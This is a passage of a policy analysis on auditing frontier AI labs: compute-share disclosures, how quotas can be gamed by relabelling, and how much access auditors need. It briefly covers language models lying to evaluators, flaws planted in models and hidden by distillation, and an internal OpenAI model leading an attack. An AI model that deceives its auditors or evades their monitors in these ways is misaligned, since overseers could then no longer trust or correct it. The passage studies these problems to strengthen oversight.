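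The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it excludes the compute Anthropic used to serve customers. It covers all safety research and doesn't show how much went to interpretability. Anthropic's separate figures on the oversight of its agents, such as the proportion of their actions that pass through a monitor (100% in August), don't measure compute.

One week is also short enough for a single training run to distort the share. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute in an ordinary week and other R&D uses 94. If a big training run doubles the 94, safety's share falls from 6% to about 3%, even though safety research still uses 6 units.

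Safety's share was higher, at 12%, within the R&D that AI systems led. AI-led work must therefore have used at most half of all R&D compute, since otherwise safety's overall share would have been above 6%. If AI-led work used a quarter, safety had 4% of the rest. Whatever the fraction, AI-led projects' share of safety compute was twice their share of all R&D compute.

According to Park, outsiders could check the estimate only if Anthropic published its category definitions along with the number and somebody re-ran the classifier on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor figures like this one with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. Re-running the classifier would catch mistakes in how recorded work was sorted, but it wouldn't reveal unrecorded work.

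### How a verified disclosure works

A verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is a regular public statement of how a company divides its compute, checked by an outside auditor. As Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor must check that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split, and that the company isn't using any other compute. Lifland considers the checking essential but the publication only desirable.

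Scaling conditions need the same checks. If a company has to stop training until it passes a test of how well it understands its models, someone must check that none of its data centres is running that training in the meantime.

Larsen and Dean set out how a company could produce a VCAD. First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. For an R&D job, the log also records the owner, the code and datasets, and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the result. For a monitoring job, it records which work the job monitors.

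The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because new chips do far more work per hour than old ones. If safety researchers use an H100 for 100 hours and capabilities researchers use a newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100s for the same time, safety has half of the raw chip-hours but only 29% of the converted ones.

Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. The company separately estimates its idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

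The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, for example 30, with each project's chance of being picked proportional to the compute it uses. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure, and the company reports any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

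Auditors may not be free to publish everything they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. A compute auditor would need at least the same rights. The overall compute split is just a few percentages, so a company should find it easier to publish than evidence about its research methods, though the project descriptions could cause similar disputes.

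### The same work as 4% or 6%

Larsen and Dean give this example of what a company might disclose:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These add up to 98%. The other 2% appears to be customer traffic that the company also trains on, which they count towards capabilities.

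As in Gan's example, the same work is a larger share of R&D compute than of total compute. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all the company's compute but about 6% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68). Anthropic's 6% is also a share of R&D compute, so at a company with this split it would be about 4% of the total. Comparing the 6% directly with a proposed quota of 25% of all compute would make Anthropic look closer to the quota than it is.

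Even the 4% could overstate safety research, because work that doesn't improve capabilities isn't necessarily about safety. For example, building a better billing page for a chatbot would presumably count as non-capabilities R&D.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to distinguish capabilities work from other work. It sets three requirements for a definition that would be used to cap capabilities work. First, cutting the compute for capabilities activities has to slow AI progress substantially. Second, this has to hold even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

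Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but they suggest dropping one or both if the definition proves too hard to apply. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt real capabilities work. They don't worry much about activities that use very little compute.

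Dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities is a sensible approach to a cap, but it could hinder interpretability research, which would then compete with training runs for space under the cap. Training a few probes would use too little compute to matter much, but training a large set of sparse autoencoders might use enough.

A share rule has a different problem because it must define safety research as well as capabilities. Three kinds of work are particularly hard to classify.

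Some interpretability research also improves models. For example, researchers might trace a model's arithmetic mistakes to a faulty circuit, and colleagues might then use the finding to train a better successor. Larsen and Dean's rule would count the project as capabilities work because it has some positive effect on capabilities. This might discourage a company from doing such research if its capabilities work is capped. The rule does less harm when it is used to decide what counts towards a safety minimum, because the company can still do the research but gets no credit for it. A looser rule would let a company claim credit for almost any attempt to work out why a model performs badly.

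Evaluations are hard to classify because one test can serve two purposes. A test of whether a model can write malware shows how dangerous the model is and whether the training team's latest method worked. Larsen and Dean count evaluations as internal inference, meaning a company's own use of its models, and divide internal inference between capabilities and safety. An auditor would have to look at what the company did with the results. The log should help a little, since it records which AI R&D jobs a piece of internal inference launched.

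Monitoring is the third difficult case, and interpretability research is moving towards it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's team from its long-term effort to understand neural networks completely to research that could help safety within about 18 months. That research includes white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity while it works. The team fears that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

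Developing a white-box monitor is clearly interpretability research, but running the finished monitor on millions of conversations is closer to an operating expense. If both count as interpretability, a company can raise its share just by having more customers.

### Meeting a quota with monitoring

Safety monitoring can use a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's system adds this overhead only to the company's riskiest work. If a monitored job needs 100 chip-hours, monitoring needs about 20 more, or about a sixth of the combined total.

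Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's example extends a system like this to all of its capabilities R&D, without buying more chips. The 64% that went to capabilities R&D now divides into about 53.3% for the R&D itself and 10.7% for monitoring it. The company's safety share then depends on what the rule allows it to count:

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute excluding customers and idle chips |
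|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D only | 4% | 6% |
| Also safeguard classifiers | 8% | 11% |
| Also monitoring of all capabilities R&D | 18.7% | 26% |

The company meets a 25% quota if it uses the most generous definition and the smaller base, even though its interpretability researchers have the same chips as before.

In Larsen and Dean's example of shifting compute out of capabilities R&D, non-capabilities R&D and safeguard classifiers together rise from 8% of all compute to 22%, close to a 25% quota. But half of that 22% is safeguard classifiers, which grow because the company has more customers to check. Both before and after the shift, the classifiers need a little over a fifth as much compute as serving the customers.

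Monitoring probably reduces risk sooner than most research does, and a lawmaker might be happy for a company to meet a safety quota with it. But a lawmaker who wants more interpretability research would need to give that research a separate line in the disclosure, and perhaps a separate minimum. Monitoring would be easy to separate because the logging scheme already treats it as its own type of job. Separating interpretability from other safety research would take more judgment.

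### An error as large as the share

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. In their summary, they don't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal for safety research.

If the 6% error is relative to each category, a reported safety share of 4% means a true share between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which is accurate enough in practice. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be anything from zero to 10%. The second reading seems more likely, because the aim is to verify a slowdown, and that depends on how much of its total compute a company could hide or mislabel.

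On the second reading, VCAD is much better suited to capping capabilities R&D than to tracking today's safety research. A company that reported 15% for capabilities R&D might actually be using 21%, but that would still be a large reduction from 64%. An auditor could tell a company that devotes 4% to safety from one that devotes 25%. But if a company said it had doubled its safety share from 4% to 8%, the auditor couldn't be confident that the share had risen at all. Interpretability is only part of safety research, so its share would be even harder to verify.

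The randomly chosen project descriptions could partly make up for this. Suppose 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities really went to improving models. The chance that a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 45%. Both calculations assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and a company would have a strong incentive to make that difficult.

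Readers could also use the same samples to roughly estimate interpretability's share, even if the company never published one. If interpretability used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute, about three of the 30 projects would be on interpretability. From a single sample, readers could conclude only that the share was probably between 2% and 27%. After a year of fortnightly disclosures, they would have 780 descriptions, enough to narrow the range to about 8–12%.

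Sampling a company's compute log cannot reveal work missing from it, but outside estimates of the company's total compute offer some protection against such omissions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents these estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, covering research, training and inference. If a company's log came to far less than the estimate, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the difference. A small gap would not show whether work was missing, because the estimates are uncertain.

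Larsen and Dean mention that misreporting can come from deception by executives or conspiracies that a company's leaders don't know about, but people also ordinarily tend to choose whichever label helps them meet a target, which can cause misreporting without anyone lying. They are most worried about capabilities work that a company has misclassified or moved onto someone else's chips, and they want each disclosure to state that the company is doing neither.

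### How SB 27 measures compute

California's SB 27 would put compute shares into law before anyone has tested these methods. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's measure of computing power "gameable and unfair". The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. A developer could choose the counting method and assign its chips to different kinds of work to make its reported R&D share as small as possible. A company with many types of chip would have more ways to do this than one with a single type.

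The share of compute a company reports for research could depend heavily on how it counts. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research and half for customers. The research chips run at 40% of their peak speed and the customer chips at 20%. If the company counts the operations the chips performed, research took 67% of its compute. If it counts every chip as running at peak speed, research took 50%. Under a 60% cap, the company would break the law by the first method but not by the second. The state could prevent this by setting one counting method and one table of chip conversion ratios for every developer.

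The agency's power to set a minimum for safety compute would have the same weakness, except that a developer would want the measurement method that made its safety share look largest.

The first independent checks come in October 2028, 18 months after the R&D cap starts, which makes the problem worse. Until then, Lifland and colleagues point out, the regulator has no power to audit the companies itself. A safety minimum could take effect as early as July 2027, so it might run for 15 months on figures that nobody outside the companies had verified. Their median forecasts are that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the first independent check would come at least nine months after that.

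Some delay is defensible, because companies need time to build the logs and nobody has yet audited a frontier developer's compute at this level of detail. But that is also a reason to start trial audits soon, while mistakes do little harm. An imperfect audit in 2027 would at least show which categories cause the most disagreement.

### Disclosure with legal liability

Until audits are good enough, the threat of punishment for false statements could partly replace them. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies start by putting their compute figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards who could be liable for a mistake would order a lot of internal checking.

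This has some advantages over relying on an auditor. People inside a company usually know about hidden or mislabelled work before an outsider could find it, and liability gives them a reason to correct the figures before publication. It also forces a company to define its terms. If OpenAI had made its Superalignment pledge in a securities filing, its lawyers would probably have insisted on defining how to count the 20%. The idea is plausible, since Anthropic already describes its compute in a securities filing, though only in general terms.

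Liability for false statements is much less useful when a company chooses a flattering definition of safety work. A company that counted all its monitoring as safety and left customer use out of the total used to calculate the share could report 26% without making a false statement. A law that relies on liability would therefore have to define the categories and the total first, with research, monitoring and evaluations reported separately, so that a company couldn't reach its quota just by relabeling its work.

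## How much access and compute an outside audit needs

An auditor can check how a company divides its compute by reading its logs, but can't tell from them whether anyone understands the company's models. For that, the auditor needs access to the models and probably to the people who trained them. Companies resist giving this access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, so it matters how much an auditor needs.

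### Four levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model does harmful things when asked, and whether it treats groups of people differently | Whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test |
| Hidden reasoning, and versions without safeguards | What the model writes to itself before answering, and what it could do if its safeguards failed | What it works out without writing it down |
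| Internal activity and weights | Whether signs of deception accompany good behaviour, and how the model behaves after retraining | Why training produced this model |
| Training records and staff | How the company trained the model, and whether its public account matches its private one | Anything the company doesn't record or declines to show |

Much pre-release testing happens at the second level. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the result preliminary. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

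In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* that access to a model's outputs isn't enough. The same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur called black-box access a necessary minimum. The two claims are compatible, but neither specifies how much more than the minimum an auditor needs.

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise supports Casper's position. A team with the model's weights and training data found the planted flaw, while a team limited to inputs and outputs did not. Because the first team had both, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

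Two proposals from January 2026 go beyond the distinction between black-box and white-box access. Jacob Charnock and colleagues also list training data, safety information and the time an evaluator gets in their work on tests for dangerous capabilities. Miles Brundage and co-authors argue in *Frontier AI auditing* that the access needed depends on the kind of research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) summarise this debate in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and then try to measure how much each resource helps an audit.

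### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues simulate an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to do one audit task. They vary how far into the audited model the probe can access, how many queries it can make, and how many parameters it has. They train a probe for every combination and find which combinations do equally well, which shows how much of one resource can replace another.

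They tried three tasks, and the answer was different for each.

In the first, the auditor estimates how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, for probes that weren't very small. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap between groups is measured from the classifier's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to take a good average.

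The second task is to catch a developer who sometimes reports the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by how often it ranks a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind the answer and then the internal layers raised the average to about 0.69.

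The third task is closest to the concerns of this debate. The probe has to spot lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had mostly lied because a prompt told them to. These are its average scores on the same scale:

| What the probe could use | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
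| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of seeing the model's internal activity came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that refused to show any internal activity could almost make up for it by providing 30 times as many transcripts. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

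These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were new to it, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probe overfit to the kind of lie it was trained on. White-box access would therefore help an auditor find uncatalogued kinds of deception much less than the headline scores suggest.

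The experiments also don't show how much more compute an audit needs as the model gets larger. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, which in the lie-detection task had at most 30,000 parameters per layer examined. The largest of the four language models is only about three times the size of the smallest, and at this scale other differences between models seem to matter more than size. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, although the two models are almost the same size.

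### Embedded evaluators

All of this assumes a finished model that the auditor can query. Amodei wants evaluators present earlier, so they can assess how a company trains its models as well as the models themselves. They would also report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own employees.

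Anthropic voluntarily began giving outside evaluators internal access in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished information and tell the public what they conclude.

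The comparison with banking is weaker than it sounds, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator and has legal powers, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. METR's staff are at Anthropic under an agreement that the company can narrow, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data METR saw included training metrics, the compute used for each kind of training, internal models' scores and forecasts for a future model (METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards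 Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders could hardly have established this from public data. The finding matters for compute thresholds because a regulator who watched only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

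Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private estimates. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

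METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February report in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can therefore still publicly disagree with it.

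The main weakness is the redactions, which removed most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's findings harder to verify, but defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research. This defense is better than most, because helping rivals speed up would increase the danger.

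In the spring pilot with four companies, METR reported that no redaction was important to its conclusions unless it noted otherwise. The autumn work went much deeper into how Anthropic does its research. If deeper access generally brings heavier redaction, giving an auditor more access may leave the public knowing less about the evidence.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued in September, in a personal capacity, that this would be a serious loss. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should work like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, outside scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. The last point is strong because people who see only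 an audit's verdict have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which helps only if they can judge the auditor.

METR's review had two other limits that matter for interpretability. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. A rule setting compute shares would depend on that check. Brinsa writes that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

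The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a similar gap. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved. In both cases, the investigators got the fourth level of access without the third. Neither case shows how well an embedded team could study a frontier model's internal activity.

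### Releasing small counterparts

If companies won't open their largest models, they could release small ones made in the same way. Upadhyay and colleagues would require this by law. A lab would have to publish the weights of an "analog" within one to three months of deploying a frontier model. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters as the frontier model, or 2 to 20 billion for a model with 400 billion. The lab would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then refine it by distillation from the large model.

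They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. That looks too low, because they allow only 5,700 chip-hours for training. On H100 chips at half their peak speed, that is about 10^22 FLOP, enough for roughly 210 billion tokens. If the analog has to learn from the same 15 trillion tokens as the large model, the 6ND formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 400,000 chip-hours, which would cost $800,000 at $2 an hour. With the same data, an analog with 2% of the parameters takes 2% of the compute, even if the company shares its data and software. Any company that can train the large model could still afford this.

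A more serious problem is that the analog might lack the behaviour that makes the large model worrying. Distillation may pass on some of that behaviour, but perhaps in a form that is harder to find. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the main detection tool found planted quirks less than half as often in models that had acquired them through distillation. An analog with no visible flaws would therefore be weak evidence that its parent is safe.

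Supporters can reply that analogs are useful for developing tools, even though they are poor evidence that the large model is safe. Thousands of researchers outside the labs could build tools on them, and an auditor with deeper access could then try the best ones on the large model. If someone found a flaw in the analog, the company would have to explain whether the large model had it too.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here than with the large model, but they are still an obstacle. Under the proposal, labs can keep their fine-grained training data and special training methods private, and the range of permitted sizes hides how big the large model is. But the proposal also calls for training or distillation scripts, or equivalent documentation, and a company could reasonably argue that these reveal some of its methods.

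### Opening internal models to competitors

Another idea, called internal model transparency, would give outsiders, mainly researchers at rival labs, access to the large models themselves. Once a lab started using a new model internally, it would have to offer them the same model. The main aim is to slow the race to automate AI research, because a lab gains less from a model that speeds up research if its competitors can use it too.

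Giving rival labs access would also improve testing. An OpenAI model meant only for internal research led the Hugging Face attack. If safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind had been able to try that model, they might have noticed the problem first. Rival labs also employ many of the people best qualified to test a frontier model, and have a strong motive to find faults in it.

Sharing the best models risks speeding up everyone who is behind. More labs would then be near the frontier, which would make any later agreement to slow down harder to reach. Supporters of sharing concede this for the short term, but argue that labs would invest less in automating research once rivals could benefit for free, so the frontier itself would advance more slowly. This may be true eventually, but labs also earn a lot of money from models that write code and would go on improving them anyway.

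The rule would also be easy to undermine, because a lab could give its competitors a weakened version or charge an absurd price. An auditor with inside access would have to confirm that outsiders were getting the same model as the company's own staff, though this is a much narrower job than auditing all of a company's compute. The rule would add testers, but rivals using the model through an ordinary interface would see only its outputs, not its internals.

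A version limited to trusted evaluators would keep most of the safety benefit and avoid helping competitors. It would also be fairly close to what the four companies in METR's spring pilot already did voluntarily.

### Matching access to scale

A law could increase an auditor's compute, time or depth of access as models grow. Compute is the easiest to calculate. Running a model on one token takes about 2N operations, and training it takes about 6ND, so an auditor who runs T tokens through the model uses this fraction of its training compute:

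2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

An auditor with a fixed fraction of the training compute can test a large model on at least as many tokens as a small one, as long as the large model was trained on at least as much data. The number of parameters cancels out because compute per token grows roughly in proportion to it in both training and testing.

If the law gives auditors 0.1% of training compute, they could run 45 billion tokens of tests on the model from the first worked example, which has 15 trillion training tokens. That is enough for 45,000 long tests of an AI agent at a million tokens each. At $2 per chip-hour and half the chips' peak speed, the compute would cost about $40,000. The actual cost would be higher because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is processing input. For the invented third model in the stepped scheme, with 100 trillion training tokens,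 the same 0.1% is enough for 300 billion tokens and would cost about $1.3 million.

An audit budget of 0.1% of training compute is plenty for behavioural tests and for training probes, but it is not enough to build a full set of interpretability tools from scratch. The earlier estimates for sparse autoencoders on every layer ran from 0.7% to 31% of training compute, so the auditor would have to use the developer's own autoencoders and check that they work. A sensible law might therefore guarantee auditors a small fraction of training compute for testing and require the company to share any interpretability tools it has already built.

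Audit time is harder to tie to scale. An auditor can run thousands of tests at once, so a model that took ten times the compute to train doesn't need ten times as many days. Auditors need the time mostly to read results, follow up odd ones and question staff. Ten business days was enough for a preliminary look at Claude Mythos 5.1, but METR needed eleven weeks for two questions about the pace of Anthropic's research. A minimum audit period before release would also start too late if the company was already using the model to build the next one, so the period should probably end before wide internal use begins.

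Depth of access should depend mainly on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that looking inside the model adds little to a fairness audit, that access to one layer is nearly enough to detect a familiar kind of lie, and that access to several layers helps when the developer might be cheating. They warn that an access rule based on one model may not suit another. The stepped scheme described earlier gave auditors white-box access only above 10^27 FLOP. On this evidence, a better rule would use compute to decide which companies must be ready to provide white-box access, and the audit's purpose to decide how much the auditor gets.

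### Keeping weights safe and auditors independent

The finding that one layer may be enough helps security, because a company can let an auditor record a layer's activity without handing over the weights. This matters because attackers target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near-misses, which would have been much more alarming if it had been holding a copy of a frontier model's weights.

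The weights should stay on the company's computers, and the auditor should examine them there. But a company that provides the equipment may be able to watch what the auditor looks for. An auditor investigating possible cheating would want a contract, or preferably a law, that forbids the company from monitoring the audit more than security requires.

An evaluator's independence is harder to protect than a model's weights. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although it accepts free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. But an evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the METR team working on Anthropic had also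 received and declined a job offer from the company before or during the work, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's contribution.

A legal right of access would remove the first of these pressures, because a company couldn't punish a critical auditor by withdrawing access. It could also settle who sees the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it from Anthropic, but it would be better if a regulator always received the full report and the public received the redacted one. That would keep trade secrets from competitors and let someone other than the company and its chosen auditor check the conclusions.

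Outside audits would need only a small number of auditors, but few people could do the job. METR's investigation took about 28 person-weeks. Placing a team of six in each of roughly five frontier labs would take about 30 people. If a third of them were interpretability specialists, those 10 would come from a field that Goodfire estimated had fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025. The labs want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. A large group of less specialised auditors with limited access could handle fairness tests and routine checks of safety frameworks, leaving the specialists free to examine how the largest models work.
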